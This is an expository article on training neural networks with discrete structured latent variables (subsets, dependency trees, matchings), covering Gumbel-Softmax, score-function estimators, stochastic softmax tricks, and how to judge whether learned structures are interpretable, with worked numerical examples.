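# Learning subsets, trees and alignments as latent variables in neural networks, and whether the learned structure is interpretable

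## What structured latent variables are and why ordinary gradients fail

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are usually trained by gradient descent. For each example, this method calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. This works well as long as the error depends smoothly on the parameters, but some networks make a discrete choice partway through. A classifier of restaurant reviews may first pick out a few words and base its verdict on those alone. A sentence model may first build a parse tree and then combine the words in the order the tree specifies. If nobody has labelled the right words or the right tree, the choice is a *structured latent variable*, which is an unobserved discrete object that the model infers on the way to its output, made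 of parts that can fit together only in certain ways.

Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, present latent structure models as a cross between two older designs, pipelines and end-to-end networks. In a pipeline, a classifier takes the output of an off-the-shelf parser as input. People can inspect the parse, but the parser passes its mistakes on to the classifier, and training doesn't correct them. An end-to-end network learns everything from the final task, but its intermediate results are long vectors of numbers with no obvious meaning. A latent structure is supposed to combine the advantages of both, since it is learned from the final task and people can still inspect it.

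### One sentence, three structures

Take the sentence "the waiter was not friendly", which a network must label as praise or complaint.

Suppose first that the network may use only two of the five words. We can write its choice as a vector with one entry per word, 1 for a word it keeps and 0 for a word it drops. Keeping "not" and "friendly" gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), one of ten possible vectors.

Or suppose the network builds a dependency tree, in which arrows run from each word to the words that depend on it, starting from an artificial root. "Friendly" hangs from the root, "waiter", "was" and "not" hang from "friendly", and "the" hangs from "waiter". This is an arborescence, a directed tree in which every node except the root has exactly one parent. Each of the five words could have any of five parents (the root or one of the other four words), so the vector now has 25 entries, one per possible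 arrow. A tree sets exactly five of them to 1, one for each word, and the chosen arrows may not form a loop. There are 1,296 legal trees, according to the formula Niculae and colleagues give for n words, (n+1)<sup>n−1</sup>.

In a different task, the network is given another sentence, "the staff were never kind", and must predict whether it follows from the original. A natural intermediate step is to align the two sentences, matching "waiter" with "staff", "not" with "never" and so on. There are again 25 entries, one per pair of words, in a 5 × 5 grid. A one-to-one matching has a single 1 in every row and every column, so there are 120 possible matchings.

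These numbers are small only because the sentence is short. A twenty-word sentence has 15,504 five-word subsets, about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> matchings with another twenty-word sentence, and about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> trees.

In all three cases the network has an *encoder* and a *downstream model*. The encoder gives every possible structure *z* a score *f*(*x*, *z*) for the input *x*, usually by adding up scores for the parts of *z*. These scores are converted to probabilities, with *p*(*z* | *x*) proportional to exp *f*(*x*, *z*). The downstream model makes the prediction from the input and the chosen structure. When the structure is a subset of the input, the encoder is called the *selector*, the downstream model is called the *predictor*, and the words the selector passes to the predictor are called the *rationale*.

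### A slope that no single sample shows

Training should make the loss small on average over the structures the encoder might pick. With *g* for the loss of the downstream model on the correct label *y*, and θ<sub>f</sub> and θ<sub>g</sub> for the parameters of the two halves, the quantity to minimise is

$$\bar g(x,y)=\sum_{z} p(z\mid x;\theta_f)\; g(x,y,z;\theta_g).$$

The downstream parameters are easy to train because we can sample a few structures, compute the ordinary gradient for each, and average. The encoder's parameters are harder because they determine the distribution we sample the structures from. If there are few possible structures, we can compute the whole sum over them and differentiate it, which is called marginalisation. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) remark in *The Concrete Distribution* that this is always the better choice when it is feasible. It is infeasible when there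 are 10<sup>25</sup> trees and we must run a neural network for each.

A toy problem shows what goes wrong with the obvious alternative of drawing one structure and differentiating through it. It comes from Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*. The structure is a single bit *z*, equal to 1 with probability σ(θ), where σ(θ) = 1/(1+e<sup>−θ</sup>) is the sigmoid function, and the loss is (*z* − 0.45)². So the loss is 0.2025 when *z* = 0 and 0.3025 when *z* = 1, and the expected loss is

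$$0.2025+0.1\,\sigma(\theta).$$

At θ = 0, its slope is 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025. This is positive, so θ should keep decreasing until the model always picks 0.

One way to sample *z* is to draw a random number *L* from the logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is the sigmoid, and set *z* = 1 whenever θ + *L* is above zero. If *L* is fixed at 0.7 and θ increases from 0 to 0.01, *z* stays at 1 and the loss stays at 0.3025. The same is true of almost every other draw, so the average slope across samples is zero and θ never changes.

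Ordinary gradients fail because the hard choice, an *argmax* (take the option with the highest score), jumps from one value to another as the scores change. Averaging the slopes gives the slope of the average only if the function has no such jumps. The usual explanation is that the argmax is not differentiable, but Paulus, Choi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Gradient Estimation with Stochastic Softmax Tricks* that this is wrong. The argmax is differentiable almost everywhere, with a derivative of zero. Many standard network components, such as the unit max(0, *s*) with its kink at zero, also have isolated points without a derivative, but they train well because they are continuous.

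In the toy problem, the missing slope of 0.025 comes entirely from the few draws that flip when θ changes. If θ rises from zero by a tiny amount ε, a share ε/4 of the draws flips from 0 to 1, because the logistic density at zero is ¼. Each flip adds 0.1 to the loss, so the expected loss rises by 0.025ε. The derivative of an individual draw does not include the effect of a flip.

### Gumbel-Max and Gumbel-Softmax

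The most widely used fix starts by rewriting the random choice so that its randomness no longer depends on the parameters, as the logistic draw above did for a single bit. The *Gumbel-Max trick* does the same for a choice among *n* options with scores *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>n</sub>, and it is easiest to derive by treating the choice as a race.

Give option *k* the weight α<sub>k</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>k</sub>) and let it arrive at a random time *T*<sub>k</sub> from the exponential distribution with rate α<sub>k</sub>, so that the chance it is still absent at time *t* is exp(−α<sub>k</sub>*t*). Option *k* wins if it arrives at some moment when all the others are absent:

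$$P(k\text{ first})=\int_0^\infty \alpha_k e^{-\alpha_k t}\prod_{j\neq k}e^{-\alpha_j t}\,dt=\frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j}.$$

This is the *softmax* of the scores, the standard way of turning scores into probabilities. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a poster session that eight students and two professors visit per hour on average, so the first visitor is a student with probability 0.8.

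A computer can draw *T*<sub>k</sub> as −log(*u*<sub>k</sub>)/α<sub>k</sub>, with *u*<sub>k</sub> uniform between 0 and 1. Taking the negative logarithm of each arrival time makes the earliest arrival the largest number, and gives

$$-\log T_k = s_k + G_k,\qquad G_k=-\log(-\log u_k).$$

The *G*<sub>k</sub> are independent draws of *Gumbel noise*, so adding them to the scores and taking the argmax selects option *k* with exactly its softmax probability. The parameters now enter only through addition, but the argmax output still jumps as the scores change.

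Two groups independently proposed in 2016 to replace it with a softmax: Maddison and colleagues, who named the result the Concrete distribution, and Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, whose name has stuck. At *temperature* τ the relaxed choice is the vector

$$X_k=\frac{\exp\big((s_k+G_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((s_j+G_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

Its entries are positive and sum to 1, and it changes smoothly with the scores. A continuous substitute for a hard structure is called a *relaxation*.

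Maddison and colleagues use three options with weights 2, 0.5 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29. Suppose the uniform draws are 0.44, 0.55 and 0.72. The Gumbel noise is then 0.20, 0.51 and 1.11, and the noisy scores are 0.89, −0.18 and 1.11. The third option has the highest score, although the first has twice its weight. At temperature 1 the relaxed vector is (0.39, 0.13, 0.48), which is far from selecting a single option. At temperature 0.1 the same draw gives (0.10, 0.00, 0.90). The largest entry is in the same place at every temperature, so rounding a relaxed sample always gives a correct sample from the original discrete distribution.

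During training, the downstream model receives the soft vector and the gradient passes back through it. At test time, the model uses hard choices. A variant, the straight-through estimator, uses the hard choice in the forward pass during training too, and keeps the soft one for the gradient. With soft vectors, the downstream model must accept in-between structures and respond smoothly to them. Niculae and colleagues give two cases where it cannot: a bit that decides which of two different networks to run, and a latent computer program, since no compiler can execute the average of two programs. The method also needs one noise draw per option, which is infeasible when the options are all the trees over a sentence. Relaxations for whole structures avoid this by putting noise on the parts.

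The technique is still in use. *Interpretable time series analysis with Gumbel dynamics* (2025) applies Gumbel-Softmax to discrete states in time series, and *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the Gumbel-Max form to pick the next reaction in a simulation.

### Bias against variance

An older method leaves the choice hard and needs nothing from the downstream model except its loss. Since the derivative of *p* equals *p* times the derivative of log *p*, the gradient of the expected loss is itself an expectation:

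$$\nabla_{\theta_f}\,\mathbb E[g(z)]=\mathbb E\big[g(z)\,\nabla_{\theta_f}\log p(z\mid x;\theta_f)\big].$$

The *score-function estimator*, also known as REINFORCE, samples a structure, computes the gradient of its log-probability, and multiplies that gradient by the loss. The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many samples approaches the true gradient.

In the toy problem at θ = 0, the derivative of log *p* is +½ when *z* = 1 and −½ when *z* = 0. A draw of 1 therefore gives a gradient estimate of 0.3025 × ½ = 0.151, and a draw of 0 gives −0.101. These average to the true slope, 0.025, but half of all draws give an estimate with the wrong sign. About 25 samples must be averaged before the typical error is as small as the slope itself. This spread in the estimates is their *variance*, and it can make training very slow. Jang and colleagues note that the variance grows in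 proportion to the dimension of the sampled vector.

The relaxed estimator has the opposite failing. Its gradient is the correct gradient of a different loss, the one with soft structures in place of hard ones. For the toy problem one can compute both errors exactly or nearly so:

| Estimator at θ = 0 | Average slope | Spread of one sample (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| True slope | 0.025 | – |
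| Differentiating a hard sample | 0 | 0 |
| Relaxation, temperature 1 | 0.017 | 0.07 |
| Relaxation, temperature 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.29 |
| Score function | 0.025 | 0.13 |
| Score function, 0.25 subtracted from the loss | 0.025 | 0.001 |

Lowering the temperature removes the bias but raises the variance. At a low temperature, nearly every relaxed sample lies close to 0 or 1, where the slope is almost zero, so nearly all of the gradient signal comes from rare samples near the threshold, where the slope is very large. The last row shows how much a well-chosen constant, or *baseline*, can reduce the variance of the score-function estimator. Subtracting a baseline never changes the estimator's average, because the derivative of log *p* averages zero. However, a single-bit problem makes this method look better than it would on structured problems, because good baselines are much harder to find when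 *z* is a tree.

The relaxed slope of 0.017 has the same sign as the true slope of 0.025, but following the relaxed gradient still leads to the wrong answer. At temperature 1, gradient descent on the relaxed loss settles near θ = −0.5, where the model picks *z* = 1 about 38% of the time, although it should never pick it. This happens because a soft *z* can equal 0.45 and bring the loss to zero, which a hard *z* cannot do, so minimising the relaxed loss favours intermediate values. In Tucker and colleagues' experiment, every unbiased estimator likewise reached the optimum, while the relaxed one settled on a random mixture. They add that lowering the temperature is enough to fix the problem in such a simple case.

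On larger problems the bias has often been worth accepting. Jang and colleagues trained networks with two layers of twenty ten-way latent choices to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. Gumbel-Softmax, at a fixed temperature of 1, reached a loss of 59.0, compared with 73.1 for the score function. Maddison and colleagues compared their relaxation with a stronger, multi-sample variant of the score-function method and found that neither was consistently better. These comparisons only measure loss, however, and a model can reach a low loss with latent choices that correspond to nothing a person would recognise.

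### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Papers in this field commonly offer interpretability as a reason for wanting latent structure, and the word covers at least three separate claims.

*Plausibility* is how well the learned structure agrees with the true one or, if there is no true one, with what human annotators marked. A selector that keeps "not friendly" scores well on plausibility.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the prediction depends on the displayed structure. Giving the predictor only the selected words does not guarantee it. A selector powerful enough to work out the label by itself could pass on "the" for every complaint and "waiter" for every compliment. The predictor would learn this code and be right every time, even though neither word has anything to do with the verdict. This problem is called *leakage*. A tree can match a linguist's analysis perfectly and still be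 unfaithful if the downstream model would give the same answer with any other tree.

*Usefulness to people* is whether seeing the structure makes someone better at a task, such as predicting what the model will do or catching its mistakes. A faithful tree with forty arrows may be too complicated to help anyone.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, Paulus and colleagues describe their structured models as more interpretable. They measured how well the learned edges and word subsets matched known ones, and observed that their best subset model picks neighbouring words while others pick scattered ones. The scores are evidence of plausibility, but the experiments did not ask anyone to use the explanations.

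Plausibility is the easiest of the three to quantify. *Precision* is the share of predicted parts that are true, and *recall* is the share of true parts that the model predicted. Neither is enough alone, since a model that predicts all 25 possible arrows over "the waiter was not friendly" has perfect recall but 20% precision. If the selector must keep exactly *k* words, *k* also limits recall, because five words cannot cover the twelve that an annotator marked. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*PR*/(*P*+*R*), and is 33% for the model that predicts every arrow.

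In trees that group words into nested phrases, the parts are the phrases. Suppose the reference tree is ((the waiter) (was (not friendly))) and the learned tree is (((the waiter) was) (not friendly)). Each has three phrases, not counting the whole sentence, which every tree contains. They share two, "the waiter" and "not friendly", so precision, recall and F1 are all 67%.

That score needs to be compared with chance. Five words can be bracketed in pairs in 14 ways, and a tree picked from these at random shares one phrase in three with this reference on average, for an F1 of 33%. If the evaluator counts the whole sentence as a phrase, the learned tree rises to 75% and the random one to 50%. An F1 is close to meaningless without a random-structure baseline counted in the same way. Subsets need a baseline too, because random selection has 40% precision when annotators have marked 40% of the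 words.

*Self-F1* is the F1 score between the trees from two training runs of the same model, without reference trees. If it is low, the trees depend more on random initialisation than on the task. If it is high but F1 against the reference trees is low, the model may have learned a consistent grammar of its own, or it may have learned only a fixed bracketing pattern. For example, a model that always brackets from left to right has a self-F1 of 100%.

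Task accuracy needs a random baseline as well. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, trained a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using either trees from a conventional parser or random trees. On the MultiNLI test set, it scored 68.2% with the parser's trees and 68.0% with the random ones. When they removed a layer that adds information from neighbouring words to each word's representation before the tree combines them, the scores were 67.6% and 66.2%. The parser's trees therefore carried some useful information, but the rest of the network could compensate for nearly all of it when the trees were random. High accuracy from a model with a latent tree doesn't show that the tree is good.

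## How relaxed gradient estimators work for subsets, trees and matchings

Gumbel-Softmax would need a separate noise draw for each of the roughly 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> trees over a twenty-word sentence. At a billion draws a second, this would take about 400 million years, and the relaxed vector, with one entry per tree, would not fit in any computer's memory. But the sentence has only 400 possible arrows, because each word has twenty candidate parents. The *stochastic softmax trick* of Paulus and colleagues adds noise to the scores of those 400 arrows, then uses a fast algorithm to find the tree with the highest total score.

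A *stochastic argmax trick* turns noisy scores for the parts of a structure into a random discrete structure, as Gumbel-Max does for a single choice. The softmax version replaces that discrete structure with a continuous one that has a usable derivative. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that both ideas are old. Their contribution was to combine them for estimating gradients, which brought scattered earlier relaxations under one definition and produced several new ones.

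### From noisy edges to a soft tree

Three points A, B and C, with an edge between each pair, form a triangle. A *spanning tree* is a set of edges that connects all the points without forming a loop, so the triangle has three spanning trees, each leaving out one edge. With the edges in the order AB, BC, AC, the trees are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

The encoder gives each edge a score, and adding random noise to the score gives the edge's *utility*. Suppose the three utilities are 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 4, 2 and 1, which we will call the edge weights and use to simplify the arithmetic.

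The hard tree is the one with the highest total utility. In symbols, with 𝒳 for the set of legal 0/1 vectors and *U* for the vector of utilities,

$$X=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\;U^{\top}x .$$

The product *U*<sup>⊤</sup>*x* adds up the utilities of the parts that *x* includes. Maximising this weighted sum over the set of allowed vectors is a *linear program*. The three trees have totals of 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69, so *X* is (1, 1, 0). If the allowed vectors are those with a single 1 and the noise is Gumbel, the formula is the Gumbel-Max trick.

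The output still jumps. If the utility of BC gradually fell, *X* would stay at (1, 1, 0) until BC's utility dropped below AC's, then switch abruptly to (1, 0, 1). The output can change gradually only if it can pass through points between the two trees. The *convex hull* *P* of the legal vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages, contains these points. For the triangle graph, *P* is a filled triangle with the three trees at its corners.

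Searching the whole patch does not change the answer by itself, because an average of trees can never have a higher total than the best tree in the average. The optimum is still a corner. To move it inwards, Paulus and colleagues subtract a *strongly convex regulariser* *f*, a bowl-shaped function that curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere, multiplied by the temperature *t*:

$$X_t=\arg\max_{x\in P}\;U^{\top}x-t\,f(x).$$

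For a single choice among *n* options, taking *f*(*x*) = Σ *x*<sub>i</sub> log *x*<sub>i</sub> gives Gumbel-Softmax. At the optimum, *U*<sub>i</sub> − *t*(log *x*<sub>i</sub> + 1) must be the same for every option, since otherwise moving a little weight from one option to another would improve the objective. So *x*<sub>i</sub> is proportional to exp(*U*<sub>i</sub>/*t*), which is the softmax.

A soft tree is a weighted average of hard trees, and a convenient *f* for trees is the negative entropy of the weights. The entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread (if several sets of weights give the same soft tree, the most even set counts). With this *f*, the solution weights each hard tree in proportion to exp(total utility/*t*), and each edge's entry is the total weight of the trees containing it. These entries are the edges' *marginals*.

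At temperature 1, a tree's weight is the product of its edge weights, so the three trees have weights 8, 4 and 2, for a total of 14. Edge AB is in the first two trees, so its entry is 12/14. At temperature 0.5, the tree weights are squared, giving 64, 16 and 4.

| | AB (weight 4) | BC (weight 2) | AC (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, temperature 1 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.429 |
| Soft tree, temperature 0.5 | 0.952 | 0.810 | 0.238 |
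| Hard tree | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 2, the number of edges in a tree. The regulariser gives up some utility in exchange for higher entropy. At temperature 1, the soft tree has a utility of 1.68, compared with 2.08 for the hard tree, but its entropy adds 0.96 to the objective, while the hard tree has zero entropy.

### What the two propositions guarantee

Paulus and colleagues prove two things about *X*<sub>t</sub>. One is that, at any positive temperature, it exists, is unique, varies continuously with the utilities, and has a derivative almost everywhere. The hard argmax already had a derivative almost everywhere, so continuity is the real gain. It means that the ordinary chain rule gives a valid gradient estimate for the encoder's score θ<sub>i</sub> of any part *i*:

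$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_i}=\sum_j\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_j}\cdot\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial U_i},$$

where 𝓛 is the loss and *x*<sub>j</sub> is the entry of part *j* in the soft structure. (When the noise is simply added, a utility rises one for one with its score, so no further factor is needed. There is also a mild technical condition on how fast the loss can change.)

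The second factor in each term was zero for hard structures. In the relaxed triangle at temperature 1, raising the utility of AC by a small amount δ raises AC's entry by 0.245δ and lowers BC's by 0.163δ and AB's by 0.082δ. The changes sum to zero because the entries must still add up to 2. So if more of AC in the tree would lower the loss, the encoder learns to raise AC's score, even though the hard tree leaves AC out.

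For some structures this second factor is hard to compute. Because the matrix of these derivatives is symmetric, we can avoid computing it by solving for the soft structure twice more: once with the utilities shifted slightly along the gradient of the loss with respect to the soft structure, and once with them shifted equally in the opposite direction. The difference between the two solutions, divided by the total size of the shift, approximates the gradient of the loss with respect to the utilities. This requires no further runs of the downstream model.

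The other proposition is about low temperatures. With the noise held fixed, the soft structure converges to the hard one as *t* shrinks to zero, provided that no structures tie for first place. Continuous noise makes such ties vanishingly unlikely. If the loss is also bounded and continuous over the whole hull, the expected soft loss converges to the expected hard loss. The limit is a random sample, because the noise remains and the hard structure varies from draw to draw. In many other models, lowering the temperature leads to the single most probable structure instead.

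Together, these results show that the gradient is unbiased for the soft loss but generally biased for the hard loss. They do not bound the bias at the temperature used in training, or establish whether the learned structure will be the true one. Setting the temperature close to zero is not a simple fix, because the estimates then become very noisy, as they did in the single-bit problem of the previous section.

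The same problem shows where the bias comes from. Its loss was (*z* − 0.45)², and training on soft values of *z* at temperature 1 settled on a mixture of 0 and 1, although the right answer was always 0. The loss 0.2025 + 0.1*z* has the same values at *z* = 0 and *z* = 1, so the discrete problem is unchanged, but relaxed training now pushes θ down without limit and reaches the right answer. The bias therefore depends on how the loss behaves between 0 and 1, at values the finished model will never use. In a neural network nobody designs that behaviour, so it is hard to know in advance whether the bias will be harmless.

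### Training soft, evaluating hard

As with Gumbel-Softmax, the model uses soft structures in training and hard ones in testing. Paulus and colleagues kept the temperature fixed during training and tuned it along with the other settings. For each model, they tried 20 or 25 random combinations of settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. In the word selection experiments, the candidate temperatures ranged from 0.1 to 2.

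The downstream model has to accept fractions during training. If it takes selected words as input, it can multiply each word's embedding (the vector that represents the word) by the word's entry in the soft subset. A graph network, in which connected points exchange messages, can multiply each message by the edge's entry, *x*. Some graph networks use one function for connected pairs and another for unconnected pairs. These compute both messages and weight them by *x* and 1 − *x*.

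The switch at the end is the weak point of this procedure. At temperature 1, 43% of the message along AC gets through in training, but none does at test time. A downstream model could learn to depend on these partial messages, even very weak ones. An embedding multiplied by 0.05 still identifies its word, because a later layer can multiply it by 20. Validating with hard structures would reveal a model that fails without these messages, and Paulus and colleagues found that the method works well if the temperature is chosen on validation data. However, that is an empirical finding about their tasks and does not follow from the propositions.

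### A pair of algorithms for each structure

The definition is general, but it is only useful if there are fast algorithms for finding both the best hard structure and the soft one. These algorithms come from different areas of mathematics and computer science, and most are decades older than the networks that now use them.

| Structure | Hard solver | Soft counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| One of *n* options | Take the highest utility | Softmax |
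| Any subset | Keep items with positive utility | Sigmoid of each utility |
| Exactly *k* items | Sort and keep the top *k* | Entropy or Euclidean relaxation |
| Exactly *k* items, with bonuses for neighbours | Dynamic program | The same program with sums in place of maxima |
| Spanning tree | Kruskal's algorithm | Matrix-tree theorem |
| Arborescence | Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm | Directed matrix-tree theorem |
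| Projective tree | Dynamic program | Perturb-and-parse |
| Matching | Hungarian method | Sinkhorn's algorithm |

### Subsets

If the subset can be any size, each item is a separate yes-or-no choice, and the single-bit method applies directly. Fixing the size at *k* makes the choices depend on each other, but the hard solver still only has to sort the utilities and keep the top *k*. With Gumbel noise, this is equivalent to drawing *k* items one at a time without replacement, where each remaining item is drawn with probability proportional to its weight. This follows from the race between arrival times, because the item that arrives second is the winner among all the items except the first.

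The early relaxations did not start from the hull. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, a selector that explains an existing model by finding the *k* features that carry the most information about its output. L2X draws *k* separate Gumbel-Softmax vectors and takes the largest value at each position. Two draws can land on the same item, so the result is a subset of *at most* *k* items. For example, if *k* = 2 and three items have weights 4, 2 and 1, two hard draws coincide with probability 3/7, and the predictor then receives one item instead of two.

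Xie and Ermon (2019), in *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, removed the repeats by adding the Gumbel noise once and softening the top-*k* step. Their sampler, which Paulus and colleagues call SoftSub, applies a softmax *k* times. After each round it adds log(1 − *p*) to each item's score, where *p* is the item's share in that round. This lowers the scores, with larger reductions for items that have larger shares. The relaxed subset is the sum of the *k* softmax vectors. In a test with four items and *k* = 2, they drew 10,000 samples at each temperature (0.1, 1 and 10) and kept the two largest entries of each sample. The frequencies of the resulting subsets came within 0.016 of the correct distribution in total variation distance, which is the largest error in the probability of any event.

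Xie and Ermon illustrate the effect of repeats with the film review "read the book forget the movie". L2X could select up to ten words, enough to keep all six, but it dropped some of them, and the sentiment model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. It isn't obvious that repeated draws caused this, because L2X doesn't sample when it explains an example. It keeps the *k* highest-scoring features, so repeats can hurt the explanation only through their effect on training.

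SoftSub can put items in the wrong order at low temperatures. Xie and Ermon prove that it keeps them in the right order at temperatures of 1 and above, but give a counterexample at 0.4 with two items and *k* = 2. The output is (1.05, 0.95), where the first item has the higher entry despite its lower score. The only legal subset here is (1, 1), so the output also lies outside the hull, and the downstream model receives a vector that is not an average of legal subsets.

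The stochastic softmax trick rules this out, because it searches only inside the hull. Paulus and colleagues tried four regularisers for *k*-subsets. Three of them lead to simple rules, each with one constant to adjust until the entries add up to *k*:

- The Euclidean regulariser, ‖*x*‖²/2, subtracts a constant from every *U*<sub>i</sub>/*t* and clips the results to lie between 0 and 1.
- The categorical entropy, Σ *x*<sub>i</sub> log *x*<sub>i</sub>, multiplies every exp(*U*<sub>i</sub>/*t*) by a constant and caps the results at 1.
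- The binary entropy, which adds the matching terms for 1 − *x*<sub>i</sub>, shifts every *U*<sub>i</sub>/*t* by a constant and applies a sigmoid.

The remaining one is the entropy of the mixture, as in the triangle, and the soft subset again consists of marginals. In fact the triangle is already an example, since its spanning trees are exactly the two-edge subsets of its three edges. The same weights of 4, 2 and 1 therefore allow a direct comparison:

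| Relaxation, *k* = 2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture entropy | (0.857, 0.714, 0.429) | (0.952, 0.810, 0.238) |
| Binary entropy | (0.808, 0.678, 0.513) | (0.908, 0.711, 0.381) |
| Categorical entropy | (1, 0.667, 0.333) | (1, 0.800, 0.200) |
| Euclidean | (1, 0.847, 0.153) | (1, 1, 0) |
| SoftSub | (1, 0.643, 0.357) | (0.966, 0.781, 0.252) |

The same temperature has different effects under different regularisers, so it needs separate tuning for each. At temperature 0.5, the Euclidean result is an exactly hard subset. This closes the gap between training and testing for this draw, but a small change in the utilities no longer changes the result, so the draw contributes no gradient to the encoder. In the beer-review experiments, the choice among the four regularisers made no significant difference.

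A richer model of the structure made more difference there. All the relaxations so far score each word separately, so a selector can easily pick words scattered across the text. *Correlated* subsets add a bonus for keeping two neighbouring words. Suppose that in "the waiter was not friendly" the utilities of "waiter", "not" and "friendly" are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9, and the other two words have utilities of zero. Without a bonus, the top two words are "waiter" and "friendly", with a total of 1.9. With a bonus of 0.5 for neighbours, "not friendly" has the highest total, 2.2.

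A *dynamic program* can find this optimum, which sorting can't, by building the solution from left to right and reusing partial results. At each word it tracks only how many words it has kept so far and whether it kept the last one. For ten words out of a 350-word review, that makes at most 22 cases per word, compared with about 6.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible subsets. For each case, the hard solver stores the best total so far. The soft version stores the sum of the exponentials of all the totals, at the chosen temperature, and the marginals follow from the derivative of the logarithm of the final sum. Training requires differentiating through this program a second time, which Paulus and colleagues found too slow, so they used the two-nudge shortcut instead. They suspect that an exact method would improve their results.

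### Trees

Kruskal's algorithm finds the best spanning tree by going through the edges from highest utility to lowest and adding each one unless it would close a loop. In the triangle, it takes AB, then BC, and rejects AC.

The soft tree needs the total weight of all spanning trees, and listing them is hopeless for large graphs. Kirchhoff's *matrix-tree theorem*, from 1847, gets the total from a single determinant. Write a matrix with a row and a column for each point. On the diagonal, put the sum of the weights of the edges at that point, and everywhere else put minus the weight of the edge between the two points. Then delete the row and column of any one point. For the triangle, deleting C leaves

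$$\det\begin{pmatrix}5&-4\\-4&6\end{pmatrix}=30-16=14,$$

which is the 8 + 4 + 2 from before. The derivative of the determinant's logarithm with respect to an edge's utility is that edge's marginal, and standard software computes such derivatives automatically. To get another temperature, divide the utilities by *t* first.

The calculation can fail numerically when some weights are vastly larger than others. Paulus and colleagues therefore kept all scores within 15 of the highest during training, which limits the ratio between any two edge weights to about 3.3 million before noise is added.

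Arborescences need a different hard solver because their edges have directions. For example, with a root and the words "not" and "friendly", the utilities might be 3 for the arrow from the root to "friendly", 1 from the root to "not", 4 from "friendly" to "not", and 5 from "not" to "friendly". The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm first assigns each word the parent with the highest utility. This makes "not" and "friendly" each other's parents, so they form a loop with no connection to the root. The algorithm then merges the loop into a single point and chooses the arrow into it that loses the least utility. Moving "not" to the root would lose 4 − 1 = 3, and moving "friendly" would lose 5 − 3 = 2, so the algorithm moves "friendly". The result is the tree a linguist would draw, with "friendly" under the root and "not" under "friendly". On a longer sentence, the algorithm repeats the process until no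 loops remain.

A directed version of the matrix-tree theorem gives the soft arborescence. The diagonal now holds the total weight of the arrows *into* each word, and the deleted row and column are the root's. In the example at temperature 1, the possible parents of "friendly" are the root, with weight 0.74, and "not", with weight 0.26. The possible parents of "not" are "friendly", with weight 0.71, and the root, with weight 0.29. Each word's parent weights add up to 1. For a twenty-word sentence, a 20 × 20 determinant replaces the sum over 10<sup>25</sup> trees.

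When an arborescence is drawn as arrows above a sentence, the arrows may cross. Linguists often use *projective* trees, in which no arrows cross, so each word and all the words below it in the tree form an unbroken stretch of text. *Perturb-and-parse*, which Caio Corro and Ivan Titov published in 2019, samples projective trees. It adds Gumbel noise to the arrow scores and runs a dynamic program that joins short stretches of text into longer ones, choosing the best way to join them at each step. It softens these choices inside the program to make the result differentiable. For this reason, Paulus and colleagues class it, like L2X and SoftSub, as a special-purpose relaxation rather than an instance of their definition.

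### Matchings

The convex hull of the one-to-one matchings is the set of all square grids of non-negative numbers in which each row and each column adds up to 1.

Suppose the model must align "not" and "friendly" with "never" and "kind". The weights (exponentials of the utilities) are 4 for not–never, 1 for not–kind, 2 for friendly–never and 2 for friendly–kind. The sensible matching (not–never and friendly–kind) has weight 4 × 2 = 8, and the crossed one has weight 1 × 2 = 2. For larger grids, the *Hungarian method* finds the best matching efficiently. Subtracting a constant from a whole row or column of utilities lowers the total of every matching equally, so the best matching stays the same. The method repeats such adjustments until the best matching can be read off.

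By analogy with trees, the soft matching should consist of marginals, which here would be 0.8 for the two sensible pairs and 0.2 for the crossed ones. But the total weight of all matchings is a *permanent*, which has the formula of a determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus, and it has no counterpart to the matrix-tree shortcut. Finding the best matching is easy, but Niculae and colleagues note that computing these marginals is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

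*Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks* (Mena, Belanger and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by using the entropy of the individual entries, −Σ *x*<sub>ij</sub> log *x*<sub>ij</sub>, as the regulariser instead of the entropy of the mixture. *Sinkhorn's algorithm* then finds the soft matching. It divides the utilities by the temperature, takes their exponentials, and then alternately divides each row by its sum and each column by its sum. In the example at temperature 1, the grid changes as follows.

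| | not–never | not–kind | friendly–never | friendly–kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After one round | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.385 | 0.714 |
| After two rounds | 0.661 | 0.328 | 0.339 | 0.672 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The limit differs from the true marginals of 0.8 and 0.2, so Sinkhorn's output is not the probability that two words are aligned. This difference is not a problem for training, because any strongly convex regulariser will work. Mena and colleagues prove that the limit solves the regularised problem exactly and converges to the hard matching as the temperature goes to zero.

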